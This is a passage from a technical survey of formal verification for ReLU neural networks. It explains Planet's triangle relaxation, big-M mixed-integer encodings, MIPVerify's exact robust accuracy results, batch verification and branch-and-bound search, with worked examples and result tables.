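NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, but it does not mean that any particular network is difficult. The networks in the proof are logic circuits written as ReLUs, and the ball covers their entire input range, so every ReLU in F is unstable, meaning that its phase is not fixed over the ball. In a trained network with a small ball, many phases may be fixed from the start. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many are not fixed and how they interact, which is consistent with the steep rise in Reluplex's running times as the radius grows.

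Training is also not guaranteed to produce networks that are easy to verify. Reluplex could not decide property 7 on a network of the same size as those on which it proved other properties within minutes. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, suggest designing networks with verification in mind. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones, though they offer no theory to explain this.

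A counterexample to robustness is short and easy to check, however long it took to find, but a proof of robustness may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some robust networks have no short proof.

### Planet and the triangle relaxation

Reluplex postpones the choice of phases, whereas *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses a SAT solver to choose them directly. Ehlers's tool, Planet, makes this practical by adding a linear approximation of the whole network, which can often rule out a partial choice of phases long before it is complete.

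The approximation replaces each unstable ReLU with three inequalities:

```
z ≥ 0
z ≥ ẑ
z ≤ u(ẑ − l) / (u − l)        for l < 0 < u
```

The first two inequalities give the lower edges of a triangle in the plane of ẑ and z, and the third gives the upper edge, a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, and researchers call it the triangle relaxation. Narrower limits give a smaller triangle. Ehlers gives similar inequalities for max pooling, which Reluplex could handle only by first converting it into ReLUs.

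For the two-neuron classifier of the previous section with ε = 1, both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ range from −2 to 2, so the third inequality becomes z ≤ (ẑ + 2)/2. Adding it up for the two neurons gives

```
z₁ + z₂  ≤  (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 + 2  =  x₁ + 2  ≤  3
```

because ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ = 2x₁. The margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ is therefore at least −0.5. Interval arithmetic gave −1.5 and the true minimum is 0.5. The triangle relaxation does better than interval arithmetic because it keeps the link between z₁, z₂ and the shared input. For a general radius the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, which certifies every ε below 0.833, compared with 0.625 for interval arithmetic and 1.25 for an exact method.

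Ehlers gets tighter limits from the same inequalities by first adding the negation of the property. He assumes that a counterexample exists and computes the range each neuron could have there. In the example with ε = 1, a margin of zero or less requires z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5. The inequality above then forces x₁ ≥ 0.5, so neither ẑ₁ nor ẑ₂ can be below −0.5. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper edge of each triangle becomes z ≤ 0.8ẑ + 0.4. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5. No counterexample exists, so Planet would certify this ball without choosing any phase. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) traces Planet on another toy network, where the tightened bound also proves the property before the search begins.

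On larger networks, the relaxation is rarely enough, so the SAT solver searches for a workable combination of phases. Before each new guess, a linear program checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the triangles of the remaining neurons. If they are not, no choice of the remaining phases can work, and Planet looks for a small group of the chosen phases that already conflict. It allows each phase constraint to be violated for a penalty, minimises the total penalty, makes the most violated constraint strict again, and repeats until the program becomes infeasible. These strict constraints are enough to cause the conflict, and the clause that forbids their combination is usually much shorter than one that lists every phase chosen so far.

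Planet can also give the SAT solver a new clause when the linear program is feasible. It finds the solution with the smallest total of the undecided z values. If even that solution has a positive z, at least one undecided neuron must be active, and Planet adds this as a clause. After each guess, Planet also passes limits through the network to find phases that the guess forces, which is much faster than solving a linear program. One weakness, which Bunel and colleagues point out, is that Planet has no rule for choosing which neurons to split first.

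Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Finding the robust radius of 100 inputs by repeated halving produced 500 queries, each with a one-hour time limit. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Once Ehlers gave them Planet's linear approximation as extra constraints, both became much faster, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the linear approximation, which any solver could use, rather than from its specialised search.

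Ehlers's second test used an MNIST network of 1,341 nodes with an accuracy of 95.05 per cent. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel away from the border by up to 8 per cent could not make the network read the image as a 4. With a limit of 12 per cent, it had not finished after four hours. When Ehlers instead limited the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels to 5 per cent, which permits large but smooth changes, the proof took nine minutes. Both proofs rule out only one rival class for one image, and they rely on ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a fixed tolerance of 0.0001.

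### Marabou and a convolutional Reluplex

Katz and a larger group released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. Like Reluplex, it repairs ReLUs first and splits only when repairs fail, but it has its own simplex engine in place of the modified open-source solver inside Reluplex. It accepts any piecewise linear activation function, including max pooling, and tightens limits by passing linear expressions through the layers as well as by using the tableau. It can also divide the input region into parts and solve them on several processors at once. Other researchers have built on Marabou, including one group that revived the abstraction-refinement scheme of 2010. Their method merges neurons into a smaller network for Marabou to check, and separates them again when a counterexample does not hold for the original network.

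The original Reluplex is also still in use. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it only to the fully connected layers at the end of convolutional networks for MNIST. They run an image through the convolution and pooling layers, take the resulting features as the centre of a ball, and use Reluplex to check whether the classification can change within that ball. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it found features that the network classifies as a 5.

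These radii measure changes to features, not pixels. A small change to the image may move its features further than 0.2, so the proof does not certify any ball around the image. To turn a counterexample's altered features back into an image, Xu and colleagues reverse the pooling and solve linear constraints for the convolution. They discard the counterexample if these constraints have no solution. The pixels of any solution must lie in the valid range but need not be close to those of the original image.

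Xu and colleagues then retrained the network on 300 of the images they had generated. Its accuracy on further images from the same generator rose from 0 to 99.65 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Such a figure can mean little, because Bastani and colleagues had already found that their network learned to resist the attack it was trained on but stayed vulnerable to another. Xu and colleagues' checks with Reluplex are better evidence, though they cover only three images. At a feature radius of 0.6, the number of reachable rival classes fell from five to two for an image of a 1, and from two to none for images of a 3 and a 6.

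## 2017 to 2019: mixed-integer programming and the first exact robust accuracies

Planet and Reluplex each use a search procedure written for neural networks, but the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi matched Planet's speed when given the same linear approximation. Researchers can therefore use an existing optimiser for the search and concentrate on encoding the network well. Several groups did this in 2017, and one of them later measured the exact robust accuracy of image classifiers with thousands of neurons.

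The verification problem can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a linear objective under linear constraints and requires some variables to be integers. Companies have long used such programs to plan production and schedule crews, so fast solvers already existed. In verification, the integer variables must be 0 or 1.

### One binary variable per ReLU

With the largest-change norm, the ball, the affine steps and the margin are already linear, and only the equation z = max(ẑ, 0) needs rewriting. Suppose that l ≤ ẑ ≤ u holds throughout the ball and that the neuron is unstable, so that l is negative and u is positive. The big-M encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and replaces the equation with four inequalities:

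```
z ≥ 0
z ≥ ẑ
z ≤ uδ
z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ)
```

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ. Since z ≥ ẑ as well, z = ẑ, and z ≥ 0 restricts this case to inputs with ẑ ≥ 0. The third inequality only requires z ≤ u, which holds anyway.

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ ẑ then requires ẑ ≤ 0. The fourth inequality becomes ẑ ≥ l, which always holds. So δ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. When ẑ is zero, δ can take either value, and z is zero in both cases.

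Rewriting every unstable ReLU this way leaves the problem's minimum unchanged. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because its equation is z = ẑ or z = 0.

The encoding is named for the large constant M that commonly replaces both u and −l. If M is too small, the encoding can exclude real counterexamples. For the two-neuron classifier of the first section with ε = 1.5, the point (1.5, 0) is a counterexample at which both ẑ values equal 1.5. With M = 1, the inequalities z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ Mδ would exclude every input at which either ẑ exceeds 1, including this one. The minimum would then be 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the classifier would be falsely certified as robust.

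Max pooling has a similar encoding. Let z be the largest of v₁, …, vₘ, where each vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and let Uᵢ be the largest upper limit among the other values. Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable per value:

```
z ≥ vᵢ                           for every i
z ≤ vᵢ + (1 − δᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ)       for every i
δ₁ + … + δₘ = 1                  each δᵢ is 0 or 1
```

Exactly one δᵢ equals 1, and for that i the first two lines give z = vᵢ. The first line also makes z at least as large as all the other values, so vᵢ must be the maximum. For every other i, the upper limit on z in the second line is at least Uᵢ, so it excludes nothing.

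A value that can't be the maximum needs no binary variable. If four values lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 to 0.9, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0 to 0.3, the maximum is at least 0.6, so only the second and third values can be the maximum.

### What a loose limit costs

A MILP solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxation admits false solutions, and the limits l and u determine how many.

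For a given ẑ, the inequality z ≤ uδ allows a larger z as δ grows, while z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ) allows a smaller one. The largest possible z therefore occurs where the two right-hand sides are equal:

```
uδ = ẑ − l(1 − δ)    so    δ = (ẑ − l)/(u − l)    and    z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)
```

This is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation that Planet uses, and z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ are the two lower edges. Tjeng and colleagues note that therefore no convex description of a single ReLU can be tighter than the relaxed encoding when only l and u are known. Constraints that also use the weights used to compute ẑ can be tighter, as a later section describes.

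For the two-neuron classifier with ε = 1, the limits −2 and 2 gave a relaxed minimum of −0.5 in the previous section. With a constant M in their place, each upper edge becomes z ≤ (ẑ + M)/2, and adding the two gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + M ≤ 1 + M. The relaxed minimum is then 1.5 − M:

| Limits on ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ | Relaxed minimum |
|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | −0.5 |
| −10 and 10 | −8.5 |
| −10,000 and 10,000 | −9,998.5 |

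The true minimum is 0.5 in every row. At M = 10, one false solution has x = (1, 0), where both ẑ values are 1. The linear program sets both δ values to 0.55, which allows each z to be 5.5 instead of 1. This is why Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, call it essential to keep the M constants small.

### What the solver does with the problem

A MILP solver first runs a presolve step, which removes redundant constraints, fixes variables that have only one possible value and tightens limits. It then solves the relaxation to get a first lower bound. It may add cuts, which are linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. If some δ is still fractional, the solver branches by creating one subproblem with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1, and treats each in the same way. For a robustness proof,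 it can discard a subproblem as soon as that subproblem's lower bound is positive.

With limits of −2 and 2, the example needs five linear programs. The first gives −0.5, so the solver branches on δ₁. Setting δ₁ = 0 gives 0.5, which settles that half, but δ₁ = 1 still gives −0.5, so the solver branches on δ₂ and gets 0.5 in both cases. With M = 10, the two halves give −3.5 and −4.5, so the solver has to examine all four combinations of phases, for a total of seven linear programs. For N unstable neurons, the full tree has 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, so a bound that settles a case early can save a lot of computation.

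Presolve would correct the limits in this tiny example by itself. But in deeper networks, the limits a solver derives automatically can be rather inaccurate, as Fischetti and Jo (2017) found in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*.

Fischetti and Jo also point out that networks are in one way easier than many other problems with big-M constraints, where even a feasible point can be hard to find. Any permitted input to a network gives a feasible point, so gradient descent can quickly find inputs with low margins, which the solver then tries to improve on.

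### The first encodings

The early MILP verifiers differed mainly in how they chose their limits. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, made the simplest choice, a single "sufficiently large" M for the whole network. They used it to decide whether any input from a given set can produce an output in another given set. Their binary variable has the opposite meaning, with 1 for an inactive neuron. They also allowed each layer's constraints to be violated slightly, with a total violation of at most 10⁻⁶ in most experiments, so that rounding would not make a real solution look infeasible.

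They tested a small controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Gurobi proved three properties of the controller and refuted a fourth, each in well under a second. The counterexample was a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushes the cart the wrong way.

Lomuscio and Maganti contrast the 300 ReLUs in the Reluplex experiments with the more than 500 that their own method handled. Their largest example, a text classifier with 512 hidden neurons, supports only a weak comparison because they fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and asked for an output that they already knew to be possible. The solver therefore only had to find one solution and never had to prove that none existed.

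Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, also used a very large M but relied less on the MILP solver. Their tool, Sherlock, computes the range of an output. To find the maximum, it searches from a random input, using a linear program at each step to find the best point in the region where all phases stay the same. When this search can no longer raise the output, Sherlock uses Gurobi to check whether any input gives an output at least 0.001 higher. If Gurobi finds one, the search resumes from there. If none exists, the current value plus 0.001 is a proven upper limit. Each successful check raises the value by at least 0.001, so the procedure must eventually stop.

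Sherlock found the output ranges of six networks with two inputs each, the largest with 1,500 neurons, in under ten minutes per network. Reluplex timed out after an hour on four of the six, but it does not compute ranges, so Dutta and colleagues had to query it repeatedly with narrower intervals. Having only two inputs also limits how many combinations of phases can occur. On random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 within 20 minutes when 5 per cent of the weights were non-zero, and none when 50 per cent were.

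Dutta and colleagues also proved that no change to a block of 50 pixels in one corner of an MNIST image of a 5 could alter its classification. The score for 5 stayed above 9.6, and no other score rose above 5.8. If the ranges had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive, because the lowest score for 5 and the highest score for another digit might have come from different altered images.

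Cheng and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute a separate M for each neuron, large enough to cover both −l and u. They also tried smaller constants, found by solving a small MILP over the two preceding layers for each neuron, and set the solver to branch on early layers first. For one image and an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, the proof took 478 seconds with M = 10,000 everywhere, 187 seconds with interval arithmetic, and 35 seconds with the small MILPs and the branching rule. When they allowed a somewhat larger change to the image, only the last version finished within an hour.

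Interval arithmetic alone did not always help. On another image, it raised the time from 517 to 764 seconds. Computing better limits could also waste time when a counterexample was easy to find. In one such case, the plain encoding took half a second, while the version with the small MILPs took more than five minutes.

Besides testing single images, Cheng and colleagues looked for the smallest change that could confuse a network on any input that it classifies with at least a chosen confidence. This requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. They express confidence as a ratio α between the probabilities of two classes. Classifiers compute these probabilities from the exponentials of their scores, so the condition becomes a linear constraint that the difference between the two scores is at least ln α. The problem was manageable for networks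 with 15 hidden neurons, but one with 70 took 37 minutes of parallel computation, and for some networks the analysis was feasible only when α was high.

Fischetti and Jo instead kept separate upper and lower limits. They write ẑ = z − s, where neither z nor s can be negative, and use the binary variable to force one of the two to zero. Working through the layers in order, they compute the largest possible z and s for each neuron with a small MILP, stopping after five minutes if necessary. They then searched for the smallest total change to an MNIST image that makes the network choose a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20 per cent above all others. The following table shows the share of 100 such searches that CPLEX, another commercial solver, finished within five minutes:

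| Hidden neurons | Layers | Finished, solver's own limits | Finished, tightened limits | Mean time, own | Mean time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 4 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 5 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 5 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

Fischetti and Jo computed the limits once per network, and the times exclude that step. The limits cover every possible image, so the same limits work for any search. Even without that step, searches on networks with about 100 to 200 hidden neurons took an hour or more. Many of the counterexamples differ from the original image in only two or three pixels, because these searches let each pixel change by any amount.

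### MIPVerify

MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, uses the same encoding but handled networks about a thousand times larger because of how it computes and uses bounds on neuron values.

It computes the limits separately for each image, over that image's norm ball only. With ε = 0.1, a pixel can then vary by at most 0.2 rather than over its full range of 1. In the two-neuron example, if each input could take any value from −5 to 5, limits valid for all inputs would be −10 and 10, and would give a relaxed minimum of −8.5 over the ball with ε = 1. Limits computed over that ball alone are −2 and 2, and raise the relaxed minimum to −0.5.

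MIPVerify keeps the limits l and u separate, as Fischetti and Jo did. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 2, a single M would have to be 2, and the relaxation would allow z to reach 1 when ẑ is 0. With separate limits, z can reach only 0.095.

Tight bounds take time to compute, and MIPVerify saves much of that time through progressive bound tightening. It first computes bounds for each neuron with interval arithmetic. If the upper bound u ≤ 0 or the lower bound l ≥ 0, the neuron is stable, so its equation is linear and tighter bounds would not improve the encoding. Otherwise, MIPVerify computes tighter bounds by solving linear programs that use the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. It computes the upper bound first and skips the lower one if the upper bound is not positive. Users can add methods of intermediate speed and accuracy between interval arithmetic and linear programming.

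MIPVerify applies the same idea to the classes. It covers all rival classes in one problem by checking whether the largest rival score can exceed the correct score. A rival whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class can never have the highest score, so MIPVerify leaves it out of the maximum.

No code was available for the four earlier verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues therefore estimated the value of their devices by removing them one at a time from their own program and verifying an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The times are averages per image:

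| Version | Computing limits | Solving the MILP | Total | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| Linear programs at once, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| Limits valid for all images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One M per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

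The third row excludes a one-time calculation of the limits that all images share. That calculation took almost an hour, or about 0.4 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images. Without the restriction to the ball, the solver took about 700 times as long.

The last row is an imperfect measure of the earlier verifiers. Nearly all of its 4,598 seconds went into computing limits by linear programming, which verifiers that took M from interval arithmetic or simply chose a large value never did. This step probably took so long because looser constraints in one layer give looser limits in the next, which leaves more neurons unsettled and in need of their own linear programs. It is fairer to compare the solving times of 133 and 0.08 seconds, which still differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

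Tjeng and colleagues also compared how quickly MIPVerify and Reluplex could find the nearest counterexample of a chosen class for small MNIST classifiers. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster. The Reluplex times came from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), so differences between computers may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

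Weng and colleagues had developed much faster methods that only prove a lower bound on the robust radius. Tjeng and colleagues used the exact results to check how close such bounds were to the true radius. For the largest-change norm, the best certified radius was less than half the true one.

### Exact robust accuracies

For the MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, MIPVerify settled all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1. It found a counterexample for 4.38 per cent of them, including the 1.89 per cent that the network misclassifies without any change, and proved the rest robust. The robust accuracy is therefore exactly 95.62 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues say this was the first exact robust accuracy determined for an MNIST classifier under the largest-change norm. The attack by projected gradient descent had found counterexamples for 4.11 per cent of the images, missing 27, while the best earlier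 certificates had shown only that at most 5.82 per cent were vulnerable.

The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, about as long as it took to train the network on one graphics processor. Each image had a time limit of 20 minutes. Where some images timed out, the true error lies between two values. The table gives all errors as shares of the test set:

| Network and training | ε | Error without changes | Attack finds | True error | Earlier upper bound |
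|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, on attacks | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | – |
| MNIST, two layers of 200, on attacks | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
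| MNIST, one layer of 500, semidefinite | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and deer. "Certified" training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, derived here from a linear relaxation. The "semidefinite" network was trained with a bound from a semidefinite relaxation instead. Training "on attacks" uses counterexamples found by projected gradient descent.

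MIPVerify improved on both the attack and the earlier certificates in every row where both existed, even on networks optimised for those certificates. However, it did not do better on every image. On the semidefinite network, the verifier its designers built for it certified 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time.

The results also depend on the solver. With the free solver Cbc, Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the first network's error to between 4.30 and 4.82 per cent, and the mean time rose from 3.5 to 19 seconds. With GLPK, also free, the range was 3.50 to 7.30 per cent.

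### Why unstable neurons determine the time

The largest network in the table, the residual one, has 107,496 ReLUs. MIPVerify timed out on only 0.31 per cent of its images and took 15 seconds on average, whereas the semidefinite network with 500 ReLUs took more than five minutes. The total number of neurons is clearly a poor guide to the difficulty:

| Network and training (ε as above) | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Rivals removed, of 9 | Mean time |
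|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 200, on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified, ε = 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

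A stable neuron contributes one linear equation, which makes the linear programs bigger but adds no cases to the search. Each unstable neuron adds a binary variable, which can double the number of cases. It also adds a triangle of false solutions, which weakens the bound. The effect is clearest in the two small convolutional networks because they have the same architecture. The one trained on attacks has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons, and its images took 39 times as long to verify.

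The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain verification time either. The residual network has by far the most and is still quick to verify, possibly because it misclassifies almost three-quarters of the images. A misclassified image is its own counterexample and needs no search. For the semidefinite network, MIPVerify removed no rival classes on average, so it still had nine to rule out for each image.

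The work also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. On the first network at ε = 0.1, the limits were tight enough to settle more than 95 per cent of the images without branching, but the hardest image required 1,387 subproblems. On a network with the same architecture trained on attacks, at least half the images needed no branching, but one in twenty needed more than 3,500 subproblems.

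### Small or specially trained networks

These successes depended heavily on which networks Tjeng and colleagues chose. The ordinary classifiers in their comparison with Reluplex had only 40 or 60 hidden neurons. All the larger networks were trained with methods designed for robustness, which also tend to make neurons stable. The network with 107,496 ReLUs classifies only 27 per cent of unchanged images correctly, and on average about 98 per cent of its ReLUs are stable over the ball, so it is close to linear there. Its verification is only weak evidence that an accurate network of the same size with ordinary training could be verified.

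Specially trained networks can still be accurate. The small certified MNIST network classifies 98.11 per cent of unchanged images correctly, and the large one 98.81 per cent. MIPVerify also settled every image for the 400-neuron network trained on attacks, so exact verification did not require a training method that computes certificates. However, that network's training also penalised large weights in the first layer, which pushes many of that layer's weights towards zero.

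Weights near zero also affected verification of the semidefinite network. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of its first-layer weights and 25 per cent of its second-layer weights to zero and scaled up the rest. The ordinary error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent, while the share of images that timed out fell from 16.5 to 3.2 per cent. The range for the true error narrowed from 14.36–30.81 to 15.03–18.26 per cent. The new certificates apply only to the altered network, so they help only someone free to deploy it. A later section covers training methods designed to produce stable neurons.

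### Later uses of the encoding

The same constraints can serve other purposes with a different objective. Fischetti and Jo used them to find the image that activates a chosen neuron most strongly, and for their 24-neuron network the solver found a provably best image within a second. The images showed no recognisable pattern. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trained network can become one component of a larger planning problem, in which the solver chooses the network's inputs along with the other decisions. It also covers the search for a smaller network that computes exactly the same function as a larger one.

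*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends MIPVerify's encoding to verify several images together, which reduces the time per image. Its verifier, BaVerLy, analyses each image's ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then solves one MILP for the remaining layers over a region that contains the activations of all the balls in the batch. If the worst-case margin over this region is positive, every image in the batch is robust.

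A negative margin is inconclusive, because the joint region may also contain activations that no image in the batch can produce. BaVerLy uses the result to identify one suspect image, verifies that image alone and continues with the rest as a smaller batch. It reuses results from the failed batch to speed up both verifications. Each image therefore gets a definite answer in the end.

A badly chosen batch can take longer to verify than its images would separately, because merging images can make more neurons unstable and so add binary variables. For example, a neuron whose ẑ lies between 0.2 and 1 for one image and between −1 and −0.1 for another is stable for each but unstable for the pair. Merging at the input layer works poorly for this reason, as even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than a typical ε. Activations of images from the same class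 tend to become more alike in deeper layers. BaVerLy groups images of one class whose neurons have similar phases at the centres of their balls, and adjusts the batch size based on which sizes have succeeded.

On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one at a time. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. The time to verify a single image still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the worst case.

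## 2018 to 2020: branch and bound built for neural networks

Reluplex repairs violated ReLUs, Planet uses a SAT solver to choose their phases, and MILP verifiers write the network as inequalities for Gurobi. In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a method that Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960 and that MILP solvers also use. All three methods split the problem into cases, compute a lower bound on the margin in each case, and discard the cases whose bound is positive.

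A branch-and-bound verifier needs a search order (which open case to take next), a branching rule (how to split it) and a bounding method. In 2020 Bunel, Jingyue Lu and four others published an extended version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which also covers ReluVal and Neurify, two verifiers by Shiqi Wang and colleagues from 2018. The known methods then compare as follows:

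| Verifier | Splits on | Chooses by | Lower bound from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLU phases | number of repairs | z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u |
| Planet | ReLU phases | no rule | triangle relaxation |
| MILP solver | binary variables | the solver's own rules | relaxed encoding and cuts |
| ReluVal | input coordinates | gradients | intervals whose ends are linear functions of the input |
| Neurify | ReLU phases | gradients | linear programs |

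Apart from the MILP solver, none of these has a search order designed for the purpose. They simply work through the open cases.

Reluplex fits the branch-and-bound description least well. One referee of Bunel and colleagues' paper objected that Reluplex's repairs resemble local search, which optimisation researchers treat as a separate class of algorithm. Bunel and colleagues count the repairs as a search for an upper bound below zero, because successfully repairing every ReLU gives a counterexample. The basic branch-and-bound algorithm also leaves out the conflict analysis that Reluplex and Planet use.

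The referee added that branch and bound is entirely standard, so the novelty lay in applying it to networks. Describing verifiers as branch and bound let researchers see which parts were interchangeable. One such part is the relaxation. On the two-neuron classifier with ε = 1, Reluplex's relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.5, while Planet's gives −0.5. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still classes most modern verifiers as branch and bound.

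### The algorithm

In its general form, the algorithm computes the worst-case margin to within a chosen tolerance:

```
 1  best ← +∞
 2  floor ← −∞
 3  open ← [the whole problem, with lower bound −∞]
 4  while best − floor > tolerance:
 5      take a problem from open
 6      split it into subproblems
 7      for each subproblem:
 8          U ← the margin at some input in it
 9          L ← a lower bound on the margin over it
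10          if U < best:
11              best ← U
12              remove from open all problems with a lower bound above best
13          if L < best: add the subproblem to open, with lower bound L
14      floor ← the smallest lower bound in open (or best, if open is empty)
15  return best
```

Here "best" is the smallest margin found so far, and "floor" is a proven lower bound on the true minimum. Line 5 applies the search order, line 6 the branching rule, and lines 8 and 9 the bounding methods. A subproblem whose lower bound is above "best" cannot contain the minimum, so lines 12 and 13 drop it.

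Verification needs only the sign of the minimum. Bunel and colleagues therefore start with "best" at zero, which discards every subproblem with a positive lower bound, and stop as soon as any input has a negative margin. With a linear program as the bounding method, and with a tie counted as a violation, the algorithm becomes:

```
1  open ← [the whole problem]
2  while open is not empty:
3      take a problem from open
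4      solve its relaxation, which gives a minimum L at an input x
5      if L > 0, or the relaxation has no solution: discard the problem
6      otherwise, if the network's margin at x is 0 or less: return x, "not robust"
7      otherwise: split the problem in two and add both parts to open
8  return "robust"
```

### Why the search ends with the right answer

Suppose line 7 always picks an unstable ReLU and adds the constraints ẑ ≤ 0 and z = 0 to one part, and ẑ ≥ 0 and z = ẑ to the other.

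Any answer is then correct. Line 6 returns an input only after running the network on it, so that input is a counterexample. A split never loses an input, because every input satisfies ẑ ≤ 0 or ẑ ≥ 0. So when the list is empty and the answer is "robust", every input in the ball belongs to some discarded problem. Line 5 discards a problem only if its lower bound is positive or it contains no inputs, so the margin is positive throughout the ball.

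The search also ends, because the tree is finite. If N neurons are unstable at the start, a branch has at most N splits. After N splits, no ReLU is left to relax, so the problem is a linear program that describes the network exactly for one combination of phases. If its minimum L is positive, line 5 discards the problem. Otherwise, the network's margin at x equals L, and line 6 returns x. So the algorithm never reaches line 7 with nothing left to split.

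The proof holds for any valid relaxation, search order and rule for choosing neurons. These choices affect only the running time. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a later section explains how rounding errors can affect it.

### Five nodes for two neurons

For the two-neuron classifier with ε = 1, the search solves the same five linear programs as the MILP solver in the previous section:

| Case | Relaxed minimum L | Input x | True margin at x | Next step |
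|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phase fixed | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | discard |
| Neuron 1 active | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | discard |
| Both active | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | discard |

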